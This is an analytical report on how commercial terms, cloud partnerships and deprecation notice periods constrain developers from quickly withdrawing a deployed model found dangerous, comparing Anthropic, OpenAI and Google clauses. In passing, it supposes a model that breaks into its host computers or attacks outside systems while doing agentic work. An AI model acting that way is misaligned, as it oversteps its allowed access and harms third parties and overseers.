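# How contracts, cloud distribution and deprecation policies limit the withdrawal of AI models

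## What withdrawing a deployed AI model involves

Withdrawing an AI model means making it unavailable to all users after its release. Most withdrawals are routine. A newer model does the same work better or more cheaply, the developer wants to reuse the old model's servers, and it tells customers in advance when the old model will stop working. Withdrawal is harder in an emergency, when the developer comes to believe that a model already on sale is dangerous and wants to remove it within hours or days, without the usual notice. The best recent evidence of how quickly this can happen is the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

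Stopping a model is technically simple for whoever controls the machines it runs on. But once a model is deployed, customers will have signed contracts for it, resellers will have listed it with their own removal dates, and some buyers will have paid in advance. Those arrangements determine whether the developer may withdraw the model at once and how much that would cost.

### From the developer to the end user

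A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and of the servers that run them. Most commercial developers keep the weights private and sell access. A customer's software sends a request over the internet, the servers compute an answer, and the answer comes back. The customer never holds a copy, so whoever runs the servers can stop serving it. (Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall those copies, and contracts do little to change that.)

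Many firms buy access to models through Microsoft, Amazon or Google, which already store their data and bill them, rather than directly from the developer. On a developer-operated platform, the developer runs the model even if a cloud company handles the billing, while on a partner-operated platform, the cloud company runs the model and sets its own removal dates. The arrangement varies from cloud to cloud and determines whose staff can turn the model off.

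The next party is the application builder, such as a software firm that sells insurers a letter-drafting tool built on another company's model. The clerk who uses the tool is the end user, and may not know which model wrote the letter or that three companies helped supply the tool.

The developer has a contract with the cloud company, the cloud company has one with the software firm, and the software firm has one with the insurer. If the developer wants to withdraw its model, it can deal directly only with the cloud company. It has promised the clerk nothing and probably has no way to warn her.

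Suddenly withdrawing a model makes it harder for a provider to keep two kinds of promise common in these contracts. One is reserved capacity, which is computing capacity for a model that a customer buys in advance for a fixed term, typically because the customer needs a steady volume of answers. The other is a service level agreement, in which the provider promises that the service will work for some minimum share of the time, usually with credits on the bill if it does not.

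### How a customer asks for a model

Customers specify a model in every request, using either a snapshot name or a general name. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version, while a general name points to whichever snapshot the developer has currently chosen. For example, a developer might sell a model under the general name "m-large", which points to the snapshot "m-large-2026-02-10". In May, the developer finishes a better version and repoints "m-large" to it. Software that requests "m-large" gets the new version the same day, with no change to its code, while software that requests the February snapshot continues to get it.

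Careful customers tend to prefer snapshots. A bank that has spent weeks checking how a model handles loan documents does not want the model's behaviour to change suddenly. But the bank's software breaks when the snapshot disappears, whereas software that uses the general name keeps working with whichever model that name now refers to.

In an emergency, a developer could repoint the general name within minutes, but this helps only if the new version is safer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) counts versions as the same model if their basic capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. A dangerous capability that comes from that run is likely to be present in every snapshot built on it, and repointing customers from the February version to the May version would then achieve very little. The developer would need to move them to an older or weaker model,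 and customers would notice the change.

### Withdrawal and its neighbours

Ordinary talk of "pulling" a model runs together several acts that contracts treat differently.

| Act | Who loses the model | Warning | What happens to a request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retirement | Everyone, on an announced date | The full notice period | It fails from that date |
| Emergency withdrawal | Everyone | Hours, days or none | It fails, or another model answers |
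| Suspension of one customer | That customer only | Often none | That customer's requests fail |
| Replacement behind an unchanged name | Users of the general name | Varies | A different model answers |

Retirement is the planned withdrawal of a model. It begins with deprecation, when the provider announces that it will remove the model on a stated date. The model keeps working until then. The time promised between announcement and removal is the notice period. Some contracts and policies also contain a safety exception, which lets the provider shorten or skip the notice period for safety reasons. How quickly a provider can withdraw a model for safety reasons depends largely on whether this exception exists and who may invoke it.

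Suspension is a temporary stop in access. Suspending all customers is a withdrawal for as long as it lasts, even if service resumes the next week. Suspending one customer, perhaps for abuse or an unpaid bill, is not a withdrawal, because everyone else keeps the model. A right to suspend one customer does not obviously include a right to suspend all of them, since one customer's misconduct is a poor reason to cut off thousands of others.

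A withdrawal is easiest to miss when the developer replaces the model but keeps its name. Requests still succeed, and a customer may learn of the change only from odd results. If the old snapshot is still sold, the developer has not withdrawn it, and anyone who wants the dangerous version can still request it by date.

### The test case

The constraints on withdrawing a model differ in kind, so a hypothetical case helps to compare them. A developer has sold a model for eight months through its own service and three cloud platforms. A bank holds reserved capacity for it, and a defence agency runs it on a network with no outside connection. New tests then show that the model crosses a danger threshold. No customer has misused the model and no law forbids it, but the developer wants to withdraw it everywhere.

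The details were chosen to make withdrawal difficult. After eight months, customers may have built the model into their work. Because the model is available on three clouds, the developer may need other companies to act. The bank has paid for something it will not receive. The developer has no physical access to the isolated network, so someone inside the agency has to switch the model off there. No customer has done anything wrong and no authority has given an order, so the developer cannot cite either of the two most convenient reasons for cutting off service.

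Tests can reveal a danger after a model is deployed because earlier testers may have failed to elicit the capability, that is, to find the prompts and tools that bring it out. The version history of Anthropic's safety policy (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of the company's evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, though it thought the risk of having missed much was low. Google DeepMind likewise warns that outsiders may put far more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than the company put into assessing them. A developer can therefore come to see a model as more dangerous after release, even though the model hasn't changed.

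### What developers have promised about models already on sale

One place to look for an answer is a developer's safety framework, its published policy on what it will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. METR, a research organisation that also tests AI models, listed twelve developers with such a policy in an edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that predates the 2026 revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post explaining the company's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, describes the original idea as a set of if-then commitments, in which certain measures follow if a model exceeds a certain capability level. In the test case the model has exceeded that level, so the next step is to find which measures the frameworks require.

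Three frameworks matter most here. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported on 19 August that OpenAI was preparing another version.

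All three companies allow for reassessing a model after release. Google DeepMind assesses risk "both before and after deployment", but it carries out its full capability assessment before a model's first external release, and again when a later version is materially more capable. It monitors unchanged models on the market, after which its risk assessments and safeguards "may be updated". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI can reopen an existing safety assessment when new data surfaces.

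Anthropic has the firmest reporting schedule. It commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering "all publicly deployed models". Between reports, it must produce a separate analysis in two situations: when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The model in the test case fits neither description well, because it is neither a new release nor an internal model. Anthropic could publish the bad news immediately, but under the letter of the policy it could wait until the next regular report.

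The consequences of a bad result are vaguer than the schedule. OpenAI's central commitment is that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. High is the lower of two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains it as capability that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. How the commitment affects a model already in use depends on what "deploy" means. If it means releasing a model, the commitment stopped applying to the model in the test case eight months ago. If it means keeping the model available, OpenAI would have to add adequate safeguards or stop serving it. The broader reading fits the commitment's purpose better, since time on the market doesn't make a model less dangerous, though a bank's lawyer would surely argue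 for the narrower one.

Google DeepMind's wording leans towards the broader reading. The company sets conditions that a model must meet to pose an acceptable risk "for further development or deployment", and "further" suggests that a model must keep meeting them after release. It does not say what happens to a released model that fails. It also lets its assessors consider what other public models can do, so an equally capable competitor with weak safeguards counts in favour of keeping the model available. The one specific step it describes for a model posing "an unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety" is that it will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", which does not take the model off the market.

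Anthropic plans to respond to a crossed threshold mostly by adding protection. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, it will "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", which include filters on what users ask and what the model answers, control over who is exempt from the filters, and tighter security. This may well be the right response, because if a filter blocks the dangerous requests and the bank keeps its loan software, everybody is better off than after a withdrawal. The test case matters when the filters are not good enough, or when they cannot be added quickly on every platform where the model runs.

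The main text of version 3.4 contains no withdrawal procedure for that situation. In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" to make its models safer, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit. These statements leave Anthropic free to act but do not oblige it to. The appendix also contains a stricter commitment to delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment applies only to highly capable models, and only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

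Older versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* addressed withdrawal more directly. An early version discussed "de-deployment", which Anthropic expected to need rarely because it tested with a safety margin. In an emergency, the company would work on the minimum extra safeguards that let existing customers keep their service. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still had a passage on what to do if a model was found to need ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not implement.

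A developer can announce that it has met one of its own thresholds even when no model on sale has met it, which leaves no model to withdraw. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, based on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that it did not consider Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

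OpenAI's recent practice concerns models that had not yet gone on sale. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), the company designated its model Astra as Critical for cybersecurity before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. Holding a model back delays its release and reduces the developer's revenue, but no customer, such as a bank, has yet reserved capacity on it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on responding to critical safety incidents. It is unclear whether a worrying test result counts as an incident when nobody has misused the model.

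At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on deployment plans. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder. Google DeepMind describes its decision-maker as "the appropriate governance function". All of these decision-makers work inside the developer, and withdrawing a model from a partner-operated platform takes further steps after they decide.

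The frameworks barely cover the outside parties. Google DeepMind's mentions neither contracts nor cloud partners, and defines external deployment as release "to entities outside of Google". OpenAI's commitment on High-capability models, quoted above, also mentions neither. Only Anthropic's framework addresses them, briefly, by listing among the Responsible Scaling Officer's duties "reviewing major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy".

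That review is a safeguard, and a diligent officer could use it to insist on a right of emergency withdrawal in every cloud agreement. But the review tests only whether an agreement is consistent with the policy, and the policy's main text does not require Anthropic to be able to withdraw a model. A cloud agreement could therefore pass even if it made Anthropic wait out a long notice period before removing the model, although it would fail if it prevented Anthropic from maintaining its filters.

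## Suspension, modification and termination rights in developers' commercial terms

A business that buys a model directly from its developer normally accepts the developer's standard commercial terms, which are separate from the terms for consumers. If the developer in the test case switches the model off this afternoon, the commercial terms determine whether it had the right to do so.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI expressly reserves a right in its public business terms to withdraw a model because it proves dangerous. Each has several narrower rights, and whether any of them covers such a withdrawal depends on a few short phrases. A large customer such as the bank may also have negotiated its own terms.

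### The texts and their dates

The relevant version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* was online on 23 November 2026. OpenAI's Services Agreement replaced older business terms on 31 May 2025, according to a notice on the company's forum, *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025). ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows a later version that OpenAI updated on 1 December 2025 and that took effect a month later.

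The May 2025 text of OpenAI's agreement still seems a good guide to the clauses on withdrawal. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* (2026), which captured the live page in August, quotes the same wording for the customer's right to leave after a reduction in service. The US government's purchasing agency approved its own version on 30 April 2026, with an identical definition of "Security Emergency", the term on which much of OpenAI's right to suspend depends. The December revision may have changed other clauses, so customers should check the live text before relying on them.

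### Ending the whole agreement

Anthropic can end its agreement with any customer for any reason, but it must give 30 days' notice (clause I.2.a). It can end the agreement immediately only when it reasonably believes that the law prohibits it from serving that customer (I.2.c). No law forbids the model in the test case, so if Anthropic withdrew the model by ending customer agreements, it would stay available for another month.

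Termination is also poorly suited to withdrawing a single model, because it ends the customer's entire agreement, including access to models that raise no concern. To remove one model this way, Anthropic would have to terminate its customers' agreements and then invite them all to sign new ones.

OpenAI has narrower termination rights and cannot terminate for convenience. Clause 11.2 lets it terminate only if the customer commits a material breach and fails to fix it within thirty days, ceases business, or becomes subject to insolvency proceedings. In clause 1.1, OpenAI also promises to "deliver the Services to Customer for the Services Term", the period stated in the customer's order. If the bank has ten months left on its order, OpenAI owes it ten months of service. OpenAI can decline to renew with thirty days' notice before the next term begins, but this does not let it end service immediately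 in an emergency.

### Anthropic's right to suspend

Suspension is quicker. Leaving aside unpaid bills, Anthropic may suspend a customer's access to "any portion or all of the Services" on five grounds (I.3.a):

- there is a "risk to or attack on any of the Services";
- the customer or one of its users is breaking the law, Anthropic's policies or its restrictions on use;
- the law forbids Anthropic to serve the customer;
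- serving the customer would materially raise the cost of providing the Services;
- a vendor cuts off something that Anthropic needs in order to give the customer access.

The grounds that concern customers, the law and vendors do not apply to the test case. The customers have complied with the terms, no law forbids the model, and the developer, not a vendor, wants to stop offering it.

Anthropic could arguably use the ground about cost to suspend access for safety reasons. Keeping the model on sale safely might require a second model to screen every request, and staff to review whatever it flags, which could make the Services materially more expensive to provide. But Anthropic would be citing money to justify a decision it had made for safety, which would invite suspicion. The argument also fails if no safeguard is good enough, because Anthropic would then have no higher cost to cite.

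The remaining ground is "risk to or attack on any of the Services". This can be read narrowly, as covering only threats to Anthropic's own systems, such as a cyberattack or a flood of traffic. The main argument for this reading is the word "to". A model that helps somebody make a nerve agent is a risk to the public *from* the Services. Lawyers also tend to interpret a vague word by the words around it, and "risk" appears beside "attack". If every serious worry about a model counted as a risk to the Services, Anthropic would hardly have needed to list illegality and vendors' cut-offs separately. Anthropic could also have easily included outsiders by adding "or a third party", as OpenAI's contract does.

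On the broad reading, a risk to a model is a risk to the Services, because Anthropic's promise to defend customers against intellectual property claims (K.1) refers to "a model that is part of the Services". A model with dangerous capabilities attracts people who want to steal it or trick it past its filters, and a catastrophe traced to it could lead a government to close the whole service. The word "or" suggests that a risk can be something other than an attack, and Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the risk exists.

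Clause M.6 also provides some support for the broad reading. Courts and arbitrators often resolve an ambiguity in a standard contract against the company that wrote it. Under M.6, Anthropic and its customers agree to treat neither side as the drafter, so a customer may not be able to rely on that rule.

The narrow reading is more natural when the danger falls on the public. The argument about government closure is too broad, because it would also let Anthropic suspend customers over almost anything that might anger a regulator. But the answer depends on the kind of danger. If tests show that the model sometimes breaks into the computers it runs on when given ordinary programming work, that is plainly a risk to the Services, and Anthropic could suspend access the same day. If they show that the model gives good advice on growing pathogens, Anthropic's servers are in no danger, and its lawyers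 would have to invoke the clause indirectly, through theft or misuse.

Anthropic could suspend all customers at once on this ground, because it has to show a risk to the Services but need not connect that risk with any particular customer. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but the terms set no minimum notice period and do not require notice before the suspension.

Anthropic must also make reasonable efforts to restore access once the problem is cured, "where curable", a qualification that suggests some suspensions may never end. Anthropic could therefore suspend access and give notice of termination on the same day, then let the agreement expire a month later. This is probably the fastest lawful way to withdraw access permanently under the terms, although it ends the customer's whole agreement.

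The interpretation of "risk to the Services" also affects Anthropic's liability. Anthropic excludes all liability for losses caused by a "Service Suspension", but that term covers only suspensions on the listed grounds. If an arbitrator decided that the danger was not a risk to the Services, Anthropic would lose this exclusion and have to rely on the contract's general cap on liability.

### OpenAI's "Security Emergency"

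OpenAI may limit or suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer violates the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if suspension is necessary to prevent or end a Security Emergency (8.2). A Security Emergency is use of the Services by the customer or an end user that "could reasonably result" in, among other things, a security risk, a "credible risk of harm", or liability to OpenAI or a third party.

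This definition includes danger to outsiders, and so avoids the main weakness of Anthropic's wording. It also requires only "use", not misuse. But the emergency must relate to what this customer and its users do with the model, and in the test case they have done nothing alarming.

The bank's software sends loan documents to the model to be summarized. Even if the model can provide dangerous information about pathogens, no one could reasonably expect loan summaries to help a terrorist. On the narrow reading, the bank's use therefore creates no emergency, and OpenAI has no right to suspend it. A company with a public chatbot built on the same model is in a different position, because any user might ask for that information.

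OpenAI's lawyers could argue for a broader reading, in which "could reasonably result" covers what might happen in the future. One of a bank's many employees might misuse the model, or a criminal might steal the bank's access keys. The criminal would arguably count as an end user, since OpenAI defines the term to include "any party" who reaches the Services under the customer's account. This argument is reasonable, but every customer has employees and keys, so it would put every customer using a capable model in a permanent state of emergency.

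The broad reading is much stronger for a model that causes harm without being instructed to. Suppose the new tests show that the model, when carrying out long tasks by itself as an agent, sometimes attacks outside computers during legitimate work. The bank's proper use then creates a credible risk of harm to a third party, and so does every other customer's. OpenAI's clause therefore fits dangers that come from the model's own behaviour better than dangers that depend on a malicious user.

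OpenAI must make reasonable efforts to notify the customer before suspending service, but it can skip prior notice where reasonably necessary. It must also try to limit the suspension to what the emergency requires. Withdrawing a model is hard to reconcile with this second duty because it is the broadest measure available. The bank could argue that OpenAI should have blocked only the dangerous requests, or cut off public chatbots but not loan software. To rebut this, OpenAI would need evidence that no narrower measure would work, such as tests in which its filters failed.

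OpenAI also has to cooperate in restoring access "once it verifies Customer has resolved the condition requiring suspension". This wording is plainly meant for a customer that has misbehaved. The bank can dismiss an employee or replace a stolen key, but it cannot repair OpenAI's model, so it is unclear what would end the suspension.

Clause 16.9 excuses failures caused by conditions beyond a party's reasonable control. It is unlikely to cover a developer's decision to switch off its own model, because that decision is within the developer's control, even if surprising test results prompted it. The clause mentions governmental action, so it would help the developer if a government ordered the withdrawal.

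### The wider right that OpenAI gave up

OpenAI used to have a right that fitted the test case much better. Clause 8.2 of OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated 14 November 2023, allowed the company to suspend access or terminate the agreement "to prevent a security risk or other credible risk of harm" to itself, the Services or any third party. The risk did not have to come from the customer's use. OpenAI promised only to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer and give it a chance to resolve the issue first.

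When the Services Agreement replaced these terms in 2025, OpenAI tied the risk to the customer's use, gave up its right to terminate over that risk, and agreed to tailor any suspension narrowly. The change came about a month after OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have made these changes to satisfy large customers, who dislike contracts that a supplier can leave at will, but this is a guess.

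The drafting history makes the broad reading of "Security Emergency" harder to defend. A customer's lawyer could point out that OpenAI chose to replace wording that covered any credible danger to third parties. OpenAI could reply that the new wording was meant to cover the same emergencies and only describes them more carefully. The customer's argument is probably stronger, because on OpenAI's reading the words about the customer's use would add nothing.

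### Whether anyone promised a particular model

The grounds for suspension matter less if the developer never promised to keep any particular model available. Removing a model would then be a change to the product, and the developer would need no special grounds for it.

There is a good case that withdrawing one model does not suspend or terminate the Services. Anthropic's definition of the Services covers its API keys (the credentials that give a customer's software access), other offerings, and related tools and documentation. OpenAI's covers its services for businesses and developers. Neither definition names a model. If a developer sells ten models and removes one, the customer's key still works for the other nine. Anthropic gives customers "permission to use" the Services, offers them "as available", and declines to promise uninterrupted use. Developers also retire old models routinely,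 and a customer who has seen this happen can hardly claim to have bought permanent access to one.

The opposing argument is strongest against Anthropic because of the wording of its terms. K.1 describes a model as "part of the Services", so switching one off looks like suspending access to a "portion" of the Services, which Anthropic may do only on one of five grounds. A right to remove any portion at will would make that list of grounds pointless.

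Anthropic could reasonably argue that the suspension clause covers one customer's access to things it still offers, whereas a withdrawal changes what it offers to everyone. On this reading, the list of grounds would still protect a customer from being singled out. A model can also be part of a service without being a permanent part of it.

OpenAI promises customers that it "will deliver" the Services for the whole term, and it warrants that they will conform in all material respects to its documentation (12.1). If that documentation lists the model and promises notice before removal, a sudden withdrawal may breach the warranty. OpenAI can edit its documentation, but a customer would object strongly if OpenAI tried to satisfy the warranty that way.

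The menu argument probably succeeds against a small firm that pays by the request and has no order naming a model. The bank is better placed because it bought reserved capacity for this model. If its order form names the model, that is a specific promise, and the bank could rely on it against any general freedom to change the product, because OpenAI ranks the order form above its general agreement when the two conflict (16.2).

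### Changing the product without ending the agreement

OpenAI's agreement also lets it "update the Services periodically", but it must email the customer if an update materially reduces what the services can do (2.3). The customer then has five business days to decide whether to leave, on thirty days' written notice. OpenAI does not have to give a reason or wait before making the update. If withdrawing a model counts as an update, this clause is the quickest way to do it under the agreement, and it requires neither an emergency nor fault by the customer.

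It is less certain whether withdrawing a model counts as an update. An update normally improves or alters something, so the word does not easily describe deleting a model that a customer uses all day. But in the same clause of the government version, OpenAI adds that it will refund unused fees in proportion if it "discontinues Services that Customer has contracted for", which suggests that its drafters thought of discontinuation as one kind of modification. The public text of May 2025 has no such sentence. OpenAI may have meant the public clause to allow discontinuation without a refund, or it may not have meant the clause to cover discontinuation at all.

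The bank may not want to use its right to leave. If the agreement ends for any reason except "termination by Customer for cause", the unpaid part of the customer's minimum spending commitment falls due at once (11.3). OpenAI does not explain whether leaving after a reduction in service counts as leaving for cause. If it doesn't, the bank would lose the model and immediately owe the rest of its commitment. Its lawyers would therefore prefer to argue that the withdrawal was a breach, a dispute OpenAI would hope to avoid by calling the withdrawal an update.

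Anthropic's main terms have no equivalent clause. Anthropic promises 30 days' notice of price increases and of most changes to the contract, but says nothing comparable about changes to the models. It could argue that this silence leaves it free to change them, while a customer could reply that Anthropic would have reserved that right in writing, as OpenAI did, if it had wanted it.

OpenAI has much more freedom with products it labels alpha, beta, preview, early access or evaluation. It can change them at any time without notice (12.3), and customers have no right to terminate because of an update to them. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a supplement updated on 13 November, also disclaim any promise that such products will be "generally available, uninterrupted or error-free". If the model in the test case still carried a preview label after eight months, OpenAI would have a strong argument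 for withdrawing the model immediately. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to keep the label longer than the engineering requires, although a bank might then refuse to buy.

The same supplement lets OpenAI remove GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build and share, "at any time for any reason without notice to you". OpenAI has written no such term about its models, although the supplement would be a natural place for one because it prevails over the Services Agreement in a conflict.

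### The infringement clause

Clause 13.3 gives OpenAI a procedure for stopping a service over intellectual property concerns, even when no customer has done anything wrong. It applies when OpenAI reasonably believes that any part of the Services is likely to become the subject of an infringement claim. OpenAI must first try to obtain the right for customers to continue, or replace or modify the affected service. If neither is commercially practicable, it may terminate the agreement on written notice and refund prepaid amounts for unused Services. The customer must promptly follow reasonable instructions, including an instruction to "cease use of the Service".

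If a publisher is likely to sue over the training data of the model in the test case, OpenAI could tell the bank to stop using the model without waiting for a lawsuit, and could end the agreement if it found no practicable remedy. OpenAI has no equivalent procedure if its tests show that the model could help to kill a large number of people, and would have to argue about what counts as an emergency or an update.

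The difference probably depends more on who pays than on how serious each problem is. OpenAI promises to pay when a third party sues a customer claiming that the Services infringe the third party's rights, so continued use can increase what OpenAI owes. A right to stop that use limits this liability. OpenAI makes no similar promise to pay for a customer's part in a disaster, so its drafters had less reason to think about stopping one. Anthropic also promises to defend customers against infringement claims, but its terms don't give it a matching right to replace or stop a service over a likely claim.

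Customers who lose a model because of a possible copyright claim are also promised a refund of their unused money, but those who lose it in a Security Emergency are not. OpenAI's fees are non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provides for a refund (6.1), and clause 8.2 does not. Under its *Service credit terms*, OpenAI may also suspend or terminate a customer's prepaid balance when it suspends use in accordance with the agreement.

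The infringement clause is an imperfect template for safety because its last step, like Anthropic's right to terminate, ends the whole agreement even if the problem lies in only one model. But the earlier steps suit the test case well, since OpenAI could replace the dangerous model with a weaker one and require the bank to stop using the original.

### Rewriting the terms and arguing about them

A developer that notices the gap only after the bad test result cannot close it quickly. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately in response to a change in law, and its changes do not apply retroactively. OpenAI must give at least 30 days' notice of changes that materially affect customers, with an exception for legal requirements. Unless the law requires it, changes to OpenAI's agreement do not apply to order forms that both sides have already signed, so the bank could keep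 its old terms until renewal.

Anthropic and its customers must try to settle a dispute informally for 45 days before starting arbitration, and OpenAI and its customers must try for 60. A customer that had lost access to a model would probably remain without it during that time. Anthropic's terms let either side seek equitable relief, meaning an order to do something or stop doing it, so a customer could ask for its access back without waiting. OpenAI's exception for such orders covers only abuse of its services and intellectual property infringement, so its customers would probably have to go through arbitration.

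A judge might well hesitate to order a company to keep serving a model that it has publicly called dangerous, so a developer that controls the servers can in practice withdraw the model first and argue about the contract later. The contract has more effect on what the developer may have to pay than on whether it can withdraw the model, but the possible cost may be enough to make its management wait.

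### Google's terms and the clauses compared

Google sells developers access to its Gemini models through the Gemini API, to which their software sends requests. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) require these customers to accept Google's general API terms too. Under a 2021 copy of the general terms, Google may suspend access without notice if it reasonably believes that the customer is violating them (Google, 2021). Google can therefore act faster than Anthropic or OpenAI, because it does not have to try to warn the customer, but it can use this clause only when it suspects a violation. It would need another clause to withdraw a model from customers who had followed the terms.

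| Right | Grounds | Notice | Duties | Test case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: suspend (I.3) | Risk to or attack on the Services, violation, illegality, higher cost, vendor's cut-off | Reasonable efforts, no fixed period | Try to restore access if the cause is curable | Depends on the kind of danger |
| Anthropic: terminate (I.2) | Any reason; uncured breach; illegality | 30 days; none in advance if illegal | None specific to withdrawal | Works after 30 days |
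| OpenAI: suspend (8.2) | Legal requirement, violation, Security Emergency | Reasonable efforts beforehand, unless urgent | Try to tailor narrowly and restore access | Doubtful for the bank |
| OpenAI: update (2.3) | None required | Email if functionality falls materially, no fixed period | Let the customer leave on 30 days' notice | Possible if removal is an "update" |
| OpenAI: terminate (11.2) | Uncured breach, end of business, insolvency | 30 days to cure a breach | Delete customer content, with exceptions | Does not apply |
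| OpenAI: terminate over infringement (13.3) | Likely claim with no practicable remedy | Written, no fixed period | Refund prepaid amounts for unused Services | Does not apply |
| Google: suspend API access (2021 terms) | Reasonable belief in a violation | None | None in the clause | Does not apply |

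## Deprecation policies and their notice periods

In their technical documentation, developers list the models they plan to remove, give a date for each, and promise customers a minimum notice period. A developer that withdrew the test-case model this afternoon would break that promise unless its policy included a safety exception. OpenAI's policy includes one, while Anthropic's does not but promises much less notice.

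### What happens on the last day

As of 18 November 2026, OpenAI sorts its models into three states: active, deprecated and shutdown. A shutdown model "no longer accepts requests through the standard API". Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, as of 15 October 2026, lists four states: active, legacy, deprecated and retired. A legacy model gets no more updates and may be deprecated next. Requests to a retired model fail, and neither company promises to redirect them to a newer one.

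On 11 December 2026, OpenAI will shut down both the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 and the general name "gpt-5", and software that requests either will break until somebody edits it. Fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained further on their own examples, stop working on the same day as the model they are based on. In *Deprecation notice* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum about a mass retirement announced that April, one customer objected especially to losing fine-tuned models that had taken so much time to adjust.

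The word "standard" in OpenAI's definition of a shutdown allows exceptions. OpenAI tells developers that they can sometimes buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. This is harmless when the model is merely old. In an emergency, a shutdown as OpenAI defines it may not remove the model from everyone, so OpenAI would also have to end access through dedicated capacity.

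In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* defined a deprecated model as one closed to new customers. It now defines one as "still functional but no longer recommended", which does not rule out new customers. If Anthropic deprecated a dangerous model today and waited out the notice period, the model might still be gaining users in its last week.

### OpenAI's safety exception

OpenAI promises three different minimum periods, depending on the kind of model:

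- at least six months for generally available models;
- at least three months for image generation models and for specialised variants of generally available models, such as versions for coding or chat;
- much less for models with "preview" in their names, "such as 2 weeks".

All three apply "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The model in the test case has been on general sale for eight months, so it would normally get six months' notice. The exception fits this case well because crossing a danger threshold is a very clear safety concern. Unlike the "Security Emergency" clause in OpenAI's contract, the exception does not require the concern to arise from what a particular customer is doing.

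A customer could still argue that safety did not "require" OpenAI to remove the model early if a filter would have blocked the dangerous requests. OpenAI also does not explain whether a "faster timeline" can mean no notice, or who decides whether a concern is serious enough.

An earlier version of the same page, OpenAI's *Deprecations*, shows that the exception was in place by 3 June 2026. That text is probably not much older, because it gives GPT-5.3-Codex as an example of a specialised variant, and OpenAI's *Changelog* dates that model's arrival in the API to 24 February 2026. An earlier version of the policy may have used other examples, and the changelog does not record when the policy began. But OpenAI was probably already using these categories when it announced the mass retirement of 22 April, because it gave most of the specialised and preview models about three months' notice and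 the generally available ones six.

In June, OpenAI also promised that if safety or compliance forced an early retirement, it would give "as much notice as reasonably possible". That sentence was still in OpenAI's *Deprecations* on 3 August but was gone by 18 November. OpenAI reorganised the whole page between those dates, so the deletion may have been just tidying. Under the August text, the bank could have asked why it received an hour's warning when a week was possible, but the November text gives it no such standard to cite.

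Between August and November, OpenAI also cut the notice it promises for image models from six months to three. On 10 November it told users of GPT Image 2 that the model would shut down on 10 February 2027, 92 days later. Users of its older image models, notified in June, got 182 days' notice.

### Anthropic's move from six months to sixty days

Anthropic promises customers with active deployments at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Anthropic states no exceptions, even for safety or compliance. The promise may not cover models that Anthropic offers only to selected customers, since these are arguably not publicly released. This could matter in an emergency, because a developer has a reason to restrict access to a model it already worries about.

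Two years earlier, in autumn 2024, Anthropic committed to giving at least six months' notice before retiring a model. It also committed to naming a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least one year away when it launched a model. Sixty days' notice, now the general rule, was then an exception that Anthropic made in a footnote for the Claude 1 family because few customers still used it.

The guaranteed date has also become weaker. Anthropic now lists a "tentative retirement date" for each active model, written as "not sooner than" a given day. These dates seem to fall about a year after release, so the model in the test case would have roughly four months left. A customer could reasonably feel misled if Anthropic retired it before then, but would have trouble arguing that a date labeled "tentative" was guaranteed.

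Anthropic probably shortened its six-month notice promise between 30 June and 13 August 2025. On 30 June it gave users of Claude Opus 3 more than six months' notice, but on 13 August it gave users of Claude Sonnet 3.5 only 76 days. It may instead have broken the promise in August. Either way, customers who had chosen Sonnet 3.5 in autumn 2024, when the six-month promise covered it, got less notice than they had been promised.

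The reason for the change was probably cost. Anthropic does not explain it in the deprecation policy, but writes there that it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Anthropic adds in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. A developer that releases models more often will therefore find long notice periods increasingly expensive.

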